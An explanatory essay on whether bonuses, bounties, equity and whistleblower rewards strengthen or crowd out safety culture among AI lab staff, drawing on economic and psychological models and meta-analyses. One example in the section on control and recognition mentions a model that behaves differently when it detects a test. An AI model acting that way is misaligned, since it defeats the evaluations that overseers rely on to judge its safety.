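# Do Financial Incentives Strengthen or Crowd Out Safety Culture Inside AI Labs?

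## Safety culture, incentives and crowding out: the basic ideas

AI developers, or AI labs, are companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta that train frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose systems of the day. They employ safety staff, whose main work is to find, measure, prevent or report dangers from the company's AI systems. Besides salaries, money reaches safety work mainly through bounties for people who report flaws, bonuses for meeting safety goals, company shares, and rewards for whistleblowers, which in AI are still mostly a proposal.

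Economists and psychologists have disagreed since the 1970s about when payments like these weaken people's existing motives. If the payments have this effect at an AI lab, the company could spend heavily on safety and end up with staff who care less about it. Otherwise, a company that declines to pay for safety work gives up an ordinary and useful tool.

One payment can have several effects at once, which makes the question hard to settle. Suppose a lab pays its engineers for each hazard they document. They may look harder for hazards. Some who used to document hazards out of conscience may start to see it as paid work and stop when the payments stop. The scheme may also attract different applicants. And if a second bonus depends on shipping a model on time, engineers may not report hazards that could delay the release. The number of hazards documented would not separate these effects.

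### What safety culture means

Safety culture is the set of shared habits by which an organisation notices dangers, reports them and makes sacrifices to reduce them. An advisory group to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) introduced the term in its 1986 review of the Chernobyl accident. The IAEA's *Safety Culture* (1991) formally defined it as the characteristics and attitudes, of organisations and individuals, that give safety issues the attention they deserve "as an overriding priority". The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's (NRC) *Safety Culture Policy Statement*, in force since 2011, puts more weight on conflicts between goals. It describes a commitment to emphasise safety over competing goals, and lists nine traits that matter most when safety clashes with production, schedule or cost.

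Attitudes are hard to inspect, and the IAEA's advisers expected every organisation to claim that it already had the right ones. They proposed to judge organisations by visible signs instead, and drew up a long list of questions. When safety concerns delay a reactor's restart, do managers use the occasion to show that safety comes first? Do staff follow procedures when a quicker method is available? Do they report their own errors, even harmless ones? Can anyone name a promotion that depended on the candidate's attitude to safety?

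At an AI lab, the equivalent behaviours would be reporting a danger, delaying a launch, questioning a superior and admitting an error. Each requires somebody to give something up, so these behaviours are better evidence of a safety culture than a mission statement is.

Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafe at any AUC*, apply lessons from industrial disasters to AI and find that incentives discourage such behaviour. In their account, company objectives reward releases, growth and scaling, while safety reviewers lack a veto. They also describe cultures of "no bad news", with Silicon Valley Bank as an example. When a stress test by the bank's risk department showed that rising interest rates would hurt its bond portfolio, the department changed core assumptions in the risk model. About two and a half years later, losses on bond sales set off the run that destroyed the bank.

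Speaking up helps only if someone acts on the concern. Engineers warned repeatedly against launching the space shuttle Challenger in the cold, and managers launched it anyway. Kroll and colleagues argue that whether a warning leads to action depends on whether the organisation has agreed beforehand to treat that kind of concern as decisive. Large technology platforms already do something similar for reliability. They set limits on service failures in advance and delay new features when a service exceeds them. This requires no bonuses, but leaders have to keep their word. Because Kroll and colleagues rely on analogies with past disasters and on published cases, they identify plausible weaknesses at AI labs but do not measure how common these are.

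The IAEA's advisers wanted managers to offer tangible rewards for commendable attitudes to safety, and warned plants against basing incentives on output alone. They allowed discipline for gross negligence or repeated failings, provided it would not lead people to hide their errors. Rewards are therefore part of a good safety culture in the document that defined the concept. This was an expert group's judgement, and it does not establish how rewards affect the motives of the people who receive them.

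### How hazardous industries measure it

Most measurement of safety culture relies on questionnaires about "safety climate", workers' shared perceptions of how much their organisation values safety in its policies and practices. *Determinants of Safety Climate in Industrial Settings* (da Silva, Bornia and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 27 studies of such questionnaires, which ranged from 7 to 81 items. The review cites research that links a good climate with fewer accidents, but only a small proportion of the studies checked scores against safety outcomes. The US National Academies nevertheless advise offshore oil and gas operators to assess their safety cultures regularly, since a survey may reveal trouble before the incident rate does.

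In two cases, the results of a safety culture survey contradicted the findings of later investigations. *‘Ladder’-based safety culture assessments inversely predict safety outcomes* (Boskeljon-Horst, Sillem and Dekker, 2022) describes the authors' 2013 survey of a Dutch military helicopter squadron. For each of 28 items, respondents chose which of five descriptions of behaviour best fitted their workplace. A few weeks later, one of the squadron's helicopters struck a light post with its rotor blades. The squadron had scored as very mature on balancing safety against the mission and on handling rule-breaking, but the accident investigators named both as causes. Antonsen's *Assessing safety culture* makes a similar comparison for Snorre Alpha, a Norwegian oil and gas installation that took part in a survey in 2003 and had a very serious incident in 2004. The survey results there also contradicted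 the investigations' findings.

Only 31 of the squadron's 76 members returned the questionnaire, and both comparisons begin with a workplace where something went wrong, so they cannot show how surveys perform on average. They are still a reason to be wary of tying pay to survey scores, which would also give staff a motive to answer favourably.

The available scores for AI labs mostly concern documents. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) defines a speak-up culture as one in which employees feel safe to report risks, concerns or failures without fear of retaliation. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave Anthropic 90% for this, based on written promises of anonymous reporting, protection from retaliation, and no non-disparagement terms that could discourage staff from raising safety concerns in public. The company scored 50% for risk culture more broadly.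 Such promises matter, but a high score for them doesn't show whether a junior researcher at the company would challenge a launch.

### Intrinsic motivation and crowding out

Intrinsic motivation is the wish to do something for its own sake or because one thinks it right. It includes both enjoyment and moral commitment. One researcher may test a model for dangerous behaviour because the puzzle is fun, while another may find the same tests tedious but run them out of a belief that people will get hurt if nobody does. Extrinsic motivation comes from something outside the activity, such as pay, promotion, praise or the fear of a sanction.

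Money may affect enjoyment and moral commitment differently, and safety staff may well have both motives. Payment might reduce enjoyment by making a game feel like a chore. With moral commitment, the problem may be more about appearances. *Incentives for prosocial activities*, IZA World of Labor's review of the economic research, explains that people may fear that taking a reward will make their motives look weak, to others or to themselves. Some would then rather not do the good deed at all. Many of the early psychology experiments paid people to do puzzles or draw, so they are mainly evidence about enjoyment, while studies of blood donors are mainly evidence about moral commitment.

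An incentive ordinarily leads people to do more of what pays more, which is called the price effect. Crowding out is a fall in intrinsic motivation caused by the incentive. The two can happen together, and whether people do more or less overall depends on which is larger. In a hypothetical case, a researcher spends ten hours a month writing up hazards that nobody asked about. The company introduces a bonus, which adds four hours through the price effect but removes three through crowding out. The total rises to eleven, and the manager sees an improvement. If the company later drops the bonus and the researcher's intrinsic motivation does not recover, the total falls to seven. If crowding out had removed six hours instead of three, the total would have fallen to eight while the bonus was still running.

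An incentive can also increase intrinsic motivation, which is called crowding in. For example, a lab's first serious bonus for safety research might persuade staff that their managers value the work, and make them keener on it for reasons that have little to do with the money.

### Titmuss and the market for blood

The debate in economics goes back to *The Gift Relationship* (1970), in which the British social scientist Richard Titmuss compared Britain, where donors gave blood unpaid, with the United States, where many sold it. He argued that payment would attract poorer people in need of cash, who were more likely to carry diseases such as hepatitis, and drive away those who gave out of altruism. He also thought that payment damaged honesty because, as Healy summarises the argument in *Last Best Gifts*, a seller with a disease has an incentive to lie and an unpaid donor does not.

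Singer (1973), in *Altruism and Commerce*, gives the figures behind the second claim. Blood donations in England and Wales rose by 277% between 1948 and 1968 and kept up with demand. In the United States, between 1961 and 1967, collections fell at blood banks that relied mainly on unpaid donors and rose at commercial banks. In New York, the share of blood from voluntary community donors fell from 20% in 1956 to 1% in 1966. Japan had begun to pay donors in the early 1950s, and by the time Titmuss wrote, paid blood made up 98% of its supply. The United States and Japan both had shortages, and American blood cost between five and fifteen times as much per unit as British blood.

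The economist Kenneth Arrow was not persuaded. He argued that a market adds a choice without taking any away, since anyone who wants to give blood can still give it. He saw no reason why one person's sale of blood should make another person less altruistic. He also thought that altruism was scarce and that a society should save it for cases where prices fail.

Singer replied that a market changes what a gift means. When nobody can buy blood, a patient depends on the goodwill of strangers, and donors know it. Once blood is for sale, the gift only saves someone money. Titmuss had collected some 3,800 answers from British donors about why they first gave, and nearly 80% expressed a sense of responsibility for others. Singer also cited an experiment to counter the idea that altruism is a scarce resource. Drivers were more likely to help a woman with a broken-down car if they had just passed a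 man helping someone change a tyre.

Singer's reply makes crowding out believable, but the figures can't prove it. As Singer conceded, countries differ in many ways besides how they obtain blood. Some Americans who stopped giving blood may have started selling it, in which case their blood was not lost. The British donors explained why they gave under an unpaid system, but nobody observed how they responded to an offer of money. Researchers have since tested this many times. *Incentivizing Blood Donation* (Niza, Tung and Marteau, 2013) was the first systematic review of such experiments. According to IZA World of Labor, recent field studies mostly find that rewards increase donations.

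### Four instruments, three routes

Financial incentives differ in who pays and what the recipient has to do. Unlike fixed pay, a contingent reward depends on taking part in a task, finishing it or doing it well.

| Instrument | Who pays | Who receives | What for | Contingent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bug bounty | AI developer | Usually people outside the company | Reporting a flaw | Yes, on the report |
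| Safety bonus | AI developer | Employees | A result on a safety measure, or a favourable judgement of their safety work | Yes, on the measure or judgement |
| Equity | AI developer, in shares or rights to shares | Employees | Working for the company | Partly: on staying until the shares vest (become the employee's own), but not on safety work |
| Whistleblower reward | Usually a public authority, out of a penalty | A person who reports wrongdoing to it | Information about the wrongdoing | Yes, usually on a penalty |

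The case for bounties is the simplest. *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs* points out that internal tests will miss some flaws. Outsiders already look for these flaws after release. Equity, unlike the other incentives in the table, doesn't pay for safety. The table includes it because it gives safety staff a personal stake in the company's value, and so perhaps in the launches they are supposed to question.

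Money can affect safety in three ways. The most familiar is by changing how much effort present staff make, which the price effect raises and crowding out lowers. When a company rewards only the work it can measure, people may also neglect the rest, which economists call the multitasking problem. For example, a team with a bonus based on the number of tests it completes has less reason to spend a month investigating a vague worry.

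Incentives can also work through selection, changing who joins, stays or leaves even if each person behaves as before. Titmuss's claim about sick donors was about selection. Kroll and colleagues observe that leading AI experts can choose their employer and do move according to how serious a company seems about safety. Pay could strengthen or weaken that sorting. High pay might attract people who care little about the mission, or keep committed people from leaving for worse-paid work elsewhere.

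The third route is willingness to speak up. An employee who would forfeit unvested shares by resigning, or whose shares would lose value if a launch slipped, has a financial reason to keep quiet. A whistleblower reward is a financial reason to speak up. Either incentive could change what people say without changing how hard they work or how much they care, so evidence about effort is of little use here.

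No controlled experiment on incentives for safety staff at any AI lab appears to have been published. The closest evidence is an interview study, *Exploring Opportunities in Usable Hazard Analysis Processes for AI Engineering* (2022). Interviewees described bonuses for staff who submitted documents on hazards that later came to light, and considered them a good influence on safety thinking. One consultant complained that some organisations analyse hazards mainly to placate newer talent. The interviews establish that such bonuses exist, but the study had no comparison group, so it can't show what the bonuses changed.

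Evidence about the effects of payment therefore has to come from studies of other groups, such as students in laboratories, blood donors, factory workers, bug hunters and corporate whistleblowers. Some of it suffers from publication bias, which arises when certain results are more likely to be published than others. Applying any of it to AI labs requires an assumption about how closely safety staff resemble the people studied. Unlike someone giving up an hour to donate blood, a safety researcher works with colleagues for a salary, may have a large shareholding, and may have a manager who wants the model released this month.

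## What theory predicts when safety work is paid for

A safety researcher who is offered a bonus for reporting flaws might come to enjoy the work less, wonder why the company needs to pay for it, or worry about looking greedy. Psychologists and economists have separate theories about these reactions. The differences matter to an AI lab because wording the bonus offer better might solve one of these problems but not another.

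### Control and recognition

The psychologists Edward Deci and Richard Ryan proposed cognitive evaluation theory in 1980. It assumes that people are more interested in an activity when they feel competent at it and feel they are doing it by choice. Their intrinsic motivation falls when they experience a reward as an attempt to control them and rises when they take it as recognition of their competence.

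If a lab promises researchers $5,000 for every ten hazard reports and a manager checks each person's total every week, the theory predicts that the payment will weaken their interest in the work. It predicts no such effect if a researcher discovers that a model behaves differently when it detects a test, and the head of safety surprises her with $5,000 and a note about what was clever in her work. But if the lab starts paying for every such discovery, researchers will come to expect the money and the advantage of surprise will disappear.

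The theory applies mainly to interesting work. Someone who labels thousands of harmful outputs may have little enjoyment to lose, so a bonus for that task should do little damage. An ordinary salary should also do little damage because it doesn't depend on any particular piece of work.

Many real bonuses are harder to classify. An annual prize for the best safety research puts pressure on everyone who wants it and also confirms the winner's ability. Unless someone asks the staff how they see the prize, the theory can explain either a rise or a fall in motivation after the fact. Psychologists also disagree about the experimental evidence. In 1994, Judy Cameron and David Pierce called for the theory to be abandoned. Deci, Koestner and Ryan defended it with a newer meta-analysis in *Extrinsic Rewards and Intrinsic Motivation in Education* (2001).

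### What workers infer from an offer of pay

Bénabou and Tirole (2003), in *Intrinsic and Extrinsic Motivation*, reach a similar conclusion without assuming that people dislike control. In their model, an employer knows how unpleasant a task is, while the worker has only a rough impression. An employer who knows that the task is unpleasant worries that the worker suspects it too, and therefore offers a bonus. The worker understands this and takes a generous offer as a sign that the task is unpleasant.

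The worker takes on the task if θ(V + b) is at least the cost she expects, where θ is the chance of success, V is what success is worth to her and b is the bonus for succeeding. A higher bonus makes the task more valuable to her, but it also raises her estimate of the cost.

Suppose a researcher values success at 20 and has a 50% chance of it, so attempting the task is worth 10 to her. She expects the burden of the work, in effort and unpleasantness, to be 8. Her manager offers a bonus of 4 for success, which makes the attempt worth 12, and she infers from the offer that the burden is probably nearer 11. She still does the work. If the manager later drops the bonus, the attempt is worth 10 again, but she now expects a burden of 11 and declines.

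In the model, bonuses increase effort while they last and reduce it afterwards. The same reasoning applies if the employer knows something about the worker's ability that she doesn't, since a large bonus may suggest that the employer doubts she will succeed. Employers in the model also offer the largest bonuses where people are least willing to work, so a simple comparison of bonuses and results can make bonuses look useless or harmful even when they help.

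In Bénabou and Tirole's model, a reward crowds out motivation only if the employer knows something relevant that the worker doesn't and is more inclined to offer the reward when the news is bad. If the employer is more inclined to offer it when the news is good, the reward raises motivation. Bénabou and Tirole give the example of a manager who moves from a fixed salary to leading a new project with performance pay, and who can reasonably take the new contract as a sign of trust. They expect crowding out to be milder at work than at school, because people in the same job usually get the same terms and much about the job is already public.

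An experienced safety researcher probably knows better than her manager how tedious an evaluation is, but her manager may know more about whether the company's leaders will act on the result. If the leaders introduce a bonus because staff have stopped reporting problems that nobody fixes, a newcomer could sensibly take it as a warning. The bonus looks more like a sign of trust if staff also get the power to delay a launch.

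Rewards that nobody promised have a different effect in this account, because they can't have been meant to steer the work and they show the worker that the employer valued the result. Cognitive evaluation theory makes the same prediction about surprise rewards, for a different reason.

### Pay and reputation

Bénabou and Tirole (2006), in *Incentives and Prosocial Behavior*, formalise the worry that taking a reward makes one's motives look weak. The person in their model chooses how much of a good deed to do in order to maximise:

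    (v_a + v_y·y)·a − C(a) + x·[γ_a·E(v_a given a, y) − γ_y·E(v_y given a, y)]

| Term | Meaning | For a researcher who reports flaws |
|---|---|---|
| a | How much of the good deed the person does | Number of flaws she reports |
| y | Reward per unit | Payment per report |
| v_a | Intrinsic value of each unit to the person | How much she cares about getting flaws fixed |
| v_y | How much the person values money | How much the payment matters to her |
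| C(a) | Cost of the deed | Lost evenings, annoyed colleagues |
| x | Visibility | How many people hear about her reports |
| γ_a | Wish to look public-spirited | Wish to look committed to safety |
| γ_y | Wish not to look greedy | Wish not to seem to be in it for the bonus |
| E(v_a given a, y) | What observers conclude about v_a from the deed and the reward | How committed her colleagues think she is |
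| E(v_y given a, y) | What observers conclude about v_y | How greedy they think she is |

The part in square brackets is the person's reputation. An unrewarded good deed that requires sacrifice is strong evidence that the person cares about the cause. Once there is a reward, some people do it for the money, and observers cannot tell who they are. The deed then improves anyone's reputation less, and people who did it partly for their reputation may do less of it.

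The size of this effect depends on how much people differ in their motives. In the simple case where concern for the cause and love of money are unrelated and vary equally across the population, observers give a good deed a weight of 1/(1 + y²) as evidence of concern, where y is the size of the reward. The weight is 1 when there is no reward, 1/2 when y = 1 and 1/5 when y = 2.

Suppose the average person has v_a = 4 and v_y = 1, the cost is a²/2, the wish to look public-spirited has a total weight (x times γ_a) of 4, and nobody minds looking greedy. The average amount of the good deed is then 4 + y + 4/(1 + y²), which is 8 with no reward, 7 at y = 1, 6.8 at y = 2 and 8.2 at y = 4. Any reward between about 0.3 and 3.7 produces less of the good deed than no reward does.

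When people mind looking greedy, their behaviour may change abruptly once the payment is large enough to make a good deed profitable. For people with other uses for their time, that payment is well above zero. A researcher who gives up a Saturday to document a flaw and gets $50 for it has still plainly made a sacrifice. Her colleagues may no longer see it as one if the payment is worth more to her than the Saturday.

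The model applies even without an audience. People often remember what they did better than why they did it, and may judge their own character by their past actions. A researcher who was paid for every report has less reason to think of herself as someone who reports out of principle, even if nobody else knows about the money.

Replacing money with public praise only partly avoids the problem. If people differ in how much they want admiration, more publicity makes observers suspect that a good deed was done for show. In one version of the model, once visibility is high, the benefit of publicity grows with the cube root of visibility, so a lab would have to make safety awards eight times as visible to double their effect.

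Incentives can also strengthen social pressure. When nearly everyone does the right thing, the few holdouts look bad. A reward that persuades more people to join makes the remaining holdouts look even worse, which adds to the pressure on them. But when a good deed is rare and heroic, each new participant makes it less distinguished. By this logic, payment should work better for routine duties, such as logging a known failure, than for publicly opposing the chief executive over a launch.

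### How large a reward has to be

These theories give different reasons why a reward might reduce intrinsic motivation. An invented example shows how this would affect the number of reports.

Suppose an employee values reporting a flaw at v = 10 because she wants it fixed. Reporting also takes time and involves awkward conversations, a burden c that varies from flaw to flaw and is spread evenly between 0 and 20. She reports a flaw when v plus any reward r is at least c. Any reward, whatever its size, reduces v by 40%, to 6.

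| Situation | Value plus reward | Share of flaws reported |
|---|---|---|
| No reward | 10 | 50% |
| r = 2 | 6 + 2 = 8 | 40% |
| r = 4 | 6 + 4 = 10 | 50% |
| r = 8 | 6 + 8 = 14 | 70% |
| Reward withdrawn, damage lasts | 6 | 30% |
| Reward withdrawn, motivation recovers | 10 | 50% |

To break even, the reward has to replace the motivation it removes, so 0.6v + r = v and r = 0.4v, which is 4 here. A reward of 2 leaves less total motivation to report than no reward, and a reward of 4 costs money without producing any extra reports.

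Even a reward that increases reporting is expensive. Out of 100 flaws, a reward of 8 per report raises the number reported from 50 to 70. The company pays for all 70, which costs 560, or 28 for each additional report. Without crowding out, the same reward would yield 90 reports and cost 720, or 18 for each additional report.

The break-even reward is also higher for people who care more. With a reward of r = 4, an employee who cares a lot (v = 20) goes from reporting every flaw to reporting 80% of them, while one who cares little (v = 2) goes from 10% to 26%. A bonus could therefore increase the total number of flaws reported at the company while reducing reports from its most committed staff.

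If the damage lasts, trying out a reward is risky. A year at r = 8 raises the reporting rate by 20 percentage points, but after the reward ends the rate falls to 30%, which is 20 points below its original level. The first year at 30% cancels the gain, and every further year is a net loss.

If motivation recovers as soon as the reward ends, the rate returns to 50% and the company keeps what it gained. The break-even reward is still 4, because it depends only on what happens while the reward is offered. A reward of 2 is still a mistake, but the harm ends when the company drops it.

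Recovery might also be gradual. Suppose the rate is 30% in the first year after the reward ends, and the remaining shortfall halves each year after that. The rate would be 40% in the second year and 45% in the third, and the yearly shortfalls would eventually add up to 40 percentage points. Two years at r = 8 would make up for that. How much damage a pilot scheme does therefore depends on how quickly people recover, which these models don't predict.

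### Measured and unmeasured work

The multitasking problem can arise even if everyone's motivation stays the same. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) models it by assuming that people are happy to work up to a point and need incentives only to go beyond it. A worker on a fixed salary does that much and is willing to divide the work between tasks as the employer asks. Once the employer pays for one of the tasks, the worker loses money by spending time on any other.

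Suppose a researcher is content to work 40 hours a week. She spends 15 hours on standard evaluations, which the lab can count, and 25 investigating odd behaviour that may turn out to mean nothing. The lab then starts paying her for each evaluation, and she works 50 hours, all on evaluations. Her measured output has more than tripled, but nobody investigates the odd behaviour any more. If that work is essential, the lab would do better to pay a fixed salary, however accurately it can count evaluations.

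The shift is so extreme because the example treats an hour on either task as equally tiring, which means that even a tiny bonus decides where every hour goes. In a more general version of the model, leaving aside risk and measurement error, the best rate of pay for the measured task is:

    B₁ − B₂ × (C₁₂ / C₂₂)

B₁ and B₂ are the value to the employer of a little more effort on the measured and unmeasured tasks, respectively. C₁₂ is how quickly one task becomes more burdensome as the worker puts more effort into the other. C₂₂ is how quickly the unmeasured task becomes more burdensome as the worker does more of it.

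If B₁ = 10, B₂ = 8 and the ratio in brackets is 0.5, the best rate is 6. It would be 10 if the tasks didn't affect each other. If they make each other easier, for instance because evaluations reveal behaviour that researchers then investigate, the ratio might be −0.5 and the best rate 14. But if the ratio is 0.5 and the unmeasured work is worth 30 instead of 8, the best rate is −5, and the lab would want to discourage the measured task even though it is useful in itself.

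Holmstrom and Milgrom use this reasoning to explain why home renovation contracts rarely include a bonus for finishing on time. Delays are common and easy to measure, but homeowners also want courtesy and careful work, which are harder to measure. Deadline clauses are common in commercial construction, where buyers can specify and check quality more easily. An AI lab that pays staff to meet a release date is more like the homeowner than the commercial buyer if it can't tell a careful safety review from a hurried one.

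Their model suggests two remedies. One is to give the easily measured tasks to one person and the rest to another. A lab could then pay bonuses to a team that runs standard tests and fixed salaries to a team that looks for unfamiliar dangers. The other is to pay less for whatever competes with the neglected task. A lab could start by removing launch bonuses for people who are supposed to raise doubts about a launch.

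### Hiring people who share the mission

A company may need fewer incentives if it hires people who already share its goals. *Competition and incentives with motivated agents* (Besley and Ghatak, 2005) analyses organisations with a mission, such as schools and charities, and workers who differ in how much they care about the mission.

In a simple version of their model, a project that succeeds is worth π to the employer and θ to the worker, who cares about the result for its own sake. The employer can pay a bonus, b, for success but can't fine the worker for failure. The worker chooses how hard to try, and the resulting chance of success is b + θ. The employer's expected payoff is then (π − b)(b + θ), so the best bonus for the employer is (π − θ)/2, or zero if θ is larger than π.

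Suppose π = 0.8. An employee who doesn't care about the mission (θ = 0) gets a bonus of 0.4 and succeeds 40% of the time. One with θ = 0.4 gets a bonus of 0.2 and succeeds 60% of the time. One with θ = 0.8 gets no bonus and succeeds 80% of the time. In this model, committed employees get smaller bonuses because the employer has less need for incentives, and money doesn't reduce anyone's commitment.

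This is encouraging for a lab that can recruit people who care about safety, but their motivation has to match the work they will do. A researcher who joins to prevent dangerous launches and one who joins to build powerful AI quickly may both say they believe in the company's mission. A match can also weaken if the company changes direction. If the researcher's θ falls from 0.4 to 0, the best bonus doubles to 0.4, but the chance of success still drops from 60% to 40%. People who are closely matched to a mission may also resist useful changes to it.

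The 2005 model takes workers' commitment as given. *Markets Incentives and the Evolution of Intrinsic Motivation* (Besley and Ghatak, 2016) adds socialisation, through which the share of motivated workers can change over time. Each firm in that model employs two workers and produces nothing unless both make an effort. A motivated safety researcher's work could similarly be wasted if the engineer who should fix a flaw she finds has no reason to do so.

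### Observations that would tell the theories apart

If reporting fell after a lab introduced a bonus, the drop would fit several of these theories. To find out which one applies, the lab would have to vary how it pays or measure something other than the number of reports.

| Theory | What to vary or observe | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive evaluation theory | Present the same payment as a target or as recognition | Motivation falls if staff feel controlled and rises if they feel recognised |
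| Bénabou and Tirole (2003) | Let managers choose who gets the offer, or use an open lottery | The lottery does no damage, because the offer reveals nothing about the task or the person |
| Bénabou and Tirole (2006) | Make the payments public or keep them private | Public payments do more damage, mainly among people who care how they look to others |
| Holmstrom and Milgrom | Track the work that the bonus doesn't cover | Unmeasured work falls as measured work rises, with no loss of motivation |
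| Besley and Ghatak | Compare staff by how much they share the mission, and track who joins and leaves | Well-matched staff work hard with small bonuses, and effort falls if the mission changes |

Each of these tests is imperfect. Private payment, for example, would not protect someone who worries about her self-image. A lottery would remove the information in an offer only if staff believed managers had no influence over the draw, and the decision to hold one could make people wonder about the task.

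People's behavior after a bonus ends would provide more evidence. If they had mainly worried about their reputation, reporting should recover, because new reports would again be unpaid and so count as evidence of concern. If the bonus had only diverted their time, neglected work should pick up. If they had concluded from the offer that the task was unpleasant, reporting should stay below its original level until they learned otherwise.

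Comparing new and long-serving staff would also help show whether an offer of pay reduces reporting because of what staff infer from it. Researchers who have worked at a lab for years already know what the work is like and how managers treat warnings, so they should learn little from the offer. If their reporting fell as much as newcomers' did, this explanation would be unlikely.

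## Laboratory experiments and the dispute between meta-analyses

Since the early 1970s, psychologists have tested crowding out by rewarding people for something they already enjoy, stopping the rewards, and watching what they do next. More than a hundred such experiments exist, and the psychologists who have combined their results disagree about how often rewards reduce interest. Other researchers have studied whether people perform better while money is on offer, which also matters to an AI lab considering a safety bonus.

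### How the experiments work

The standard design comes from Edward Deci's doctoral research. In *Effects of externally mediated rewards on intrinsic motivation* (1971), he described three experiments on a total of 56 students.

The first experiment used a puzzle in which people fit three-dimensional blocks together to match a drawing. Twenty-four students came to three sessions on different days. In the middle of a session, the experimenter left the room for eight minutes on a pretext. The students could carry on with the puzzles, read magazines or do nothing, while someone secretly timed how long they spent on the puzzles. Nobody was paying them or appeared to be watching, so Deci treated the time spent on the puzzles as a measure of intrinsic motivation, which psychologists call the free-choice measure.

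In the second session, Deci offered half the students $1 for each puzzle they solved. In the third, he told those students that the money had run out. *Beyond Reinforcement* (Ryan, Ryan and Di Domenico, 2019) reports that they then spent much less time on the puzzles than they had in the first session. Their interest also fell relative to that of the unpaid students, but the difference was only marginally significant.

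Deci also ran an experiment at a student newspaper, where two teams of four wrote headlines. He paid one team 50 cents a headline for three weeks and then stopped. The unpaid team kept getting faster, while the paid team barely improved and tended to miss more work. But there were only two teams, so any other difference between them could explain the result. In the third experiment, Deci replaced money with praise. Interest held steady among students who received praise and declined among the others.

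Lepper, Greene and Nisbett (1973) used the same idea with nursery school children. They selected the half who had shown the most interest in a new drawing activity. They promised some of these children a "good player" award for drawing, surprised others with the same award afterwards, and gave the rest nothing. Later, when the children could choose what to do, those who had expected the award spent about half as much time drawing as either of the other groups. The children who got the surprise award didn't lose interest, so the award alone can't explain the drop.

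Further experiments narrowed down when rewards reduce interest. Students whom Deci paid just for turning up did not lose interest. Praise increased interest when it conveyed that people were doing well, but not when it put pressure on them. In 2010, Murayama and colleagues had people play a stopwatch game in a brain scanner. Those who had expected payment for success played less in their free time afterwards than those who had received a surprise payment. Once the money stopped, the group that had expected payment also showed less activity in brain regions that respond to rewards.

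The free-choice measure has weaknesses. Someone who ignores the puzzles during a break may have had enough of them for the day, which is more likely after working hard for money. A student might also resent losing the payments or suspect that the break is part of the test. Ryan and colleagues, who work in the tradition that Deci founded, acknowledge that his early samples were very small and think a journal would probably reject the 1971 paper today.

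### The dispute over the combined results

A meta-analysis combines the results of many studies. Because the experiments used different tasks, the analyst first converts each result to a common scale. The usual scale here is d, the difference between the averages of the rewarded and unrewarded groups divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individuals vary. If d is −0.4, a randomly chosen person from the rewarded group will show less interest than a randomly chosen person from the unrewarded group about 61% of the time, compared with 50% if the reward had no effect.

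Cameron and Pierce combined about 100 studies in 1994 and found that rewards did not reduce intrinsic motivation overall, and that praise increased it. Motivation fell only when people expected a tangible reward, such as money or a prize, simply for doing a task, and then only slightly. In *The Debate About Rewards and Intrinsic Motivation* (1996), Cameron and Pierce described these conditions as highly restricted and easy to avoid. Eisenberger and Cameron reached a similar conclusion the same year in *Detrimental Effects of Reward*, based on 25 years of research on interest and creativity.

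In a larger meta-analysis of 128 experiments, Deci, Koestner and Ryan (1999) found that all the main kinds of promised, contingent reward reduced the time people later spent on a task. *When do extrinsic rewards undermine intrinsic motivation?* (Lehtivuori, 2023) followed their procedure with 142 laboratory experiments and found similar results.

| Type of reward | Effect on free-choice time, 1999 (d) | Effect on free-choice time, 2023 (d) |
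|---|---|---|
| For taking part in the task | −0.40 | −0.42 |
| For finishing the task | −0.36 | −0.48 |
| For performing well | −0.28 | −0.24 |
| Unexpected | No significant effect | No significant effect |
| Not tied to the task | No significant effect | No significant effect |
| Praise | +0.33 | +0.33 |

Deci's group also argued that the 1994 analysis contained wrong numbers and misclassified experiments. Cameron, Banko and Pierce responded in 2001 with a new meta-analysis. They found that rewards increased later interest in dull tasks, and that praise increased interest in enjoyable ones. Interest in enjoyable tasks fell when people expected a tangible reward that was only loosely tied to performance. When a reward depended on reaching a certain standard, interest rose or stayed the same.

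Cameron had already mentioned this meta-analysis in a commentary. Deci, Ryan and Koestner (2001) replied in *The pervasive negative effects of rewards on intrinsic motivation* that it was her group's fourth and seemed to contain the same types of errors as the first three.

### Why they got different answers

Both groups worked largely from the same experiments, and part of their disagreement was about which ones to average together. Suppose researchers promise money for an interesting task in 40 experiments and find an average effect on interest of −0.4. In another 20 they offer money for a dull task and find +0.2, and in a further 20 they use praise and find +0.3. The average of all 80 is about −0.08, which looks like no effect, while the first 40 alone show a clear loss of interest. Both calculations are correct, but the −0.4 is the relevant figure for a company that wants to pay people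 for work they find interesting.

Deci and his colleagues had good reason to separate interesting tasks from dull ones, because their theory is about interesting work. Cameron's side also had a reasonable argument, because many people who get bonuses do work they would never do for fun.

The groups also classified rewards differently. A payment of $1 for each puzzle solved could count as a reward for finishing a task or as a reward for performance. If an analyst counts it as a reward for performance, the harm it does lowers the average for that category. If the analyst reserves the category for rewards given for reaching a set score or beating others, performance rewards look safer.

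Performance rewards also make it hard to choose a fair comparison group. Someone who wins a bonus for doing well learns that they did well, which may increase their interest as praise does. Comparing winners with unpaid people who get no feedback therefore measures the combined effect of the money and the positive feedback. To isolate the effect of the money, the experimenter has to give the unpaid group the same feedback. At a company, however, some employees receive the money and the feedback together, while others receive neither.

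The results also depend on the measure. Besides timing people, many experimenters asked them how interesting they found the task, and Lehtivuori found much weaker effects on these ratings. Rewards for taking part reduced reported interest slightly (d = −0.16), while rewards for performing well increased it slightly (d = 0.11). People who had earned a performance reward therefore spent less of their free time on the task but rated it as a little more interesting. They may have become less aware of their own motives, or lost the habit of doing the task for free while still liking it as much.

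Both sides accept that sincere praise usually helps and that surprise rewards do little harm. They also agree that people tend to spend less time on an enjoyable task after a promised reward for simply doing it has ended. Their main unresolved disagreement is about rewards for good performance, which most companies would call bonuses.

### Small samples and missing results

A meta-analysis can't fix problems shared by most of the experiments it includes. In *Do Monetary Incentives Undermine Performance on Intrinsically Enjoyable Tasks?*, Esteves-Sorenson and Broce (2022) reviewed over 100 earlier tests and found a median of only 15 people per experimental condition.

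With 15 people in each group and a true effect of −0.4, an experiment would find a statistically significant result a little under 20% of the time. The result would be significant only if the groups differed by at least about 0.75, nearly twice the true effect. If journals mostly publish significant results, the published experiments will exaggerate the effect even if every researcher is honest. To detect an effect of −0.4 in 80% of attempts, a team would need about 100 people in each group.

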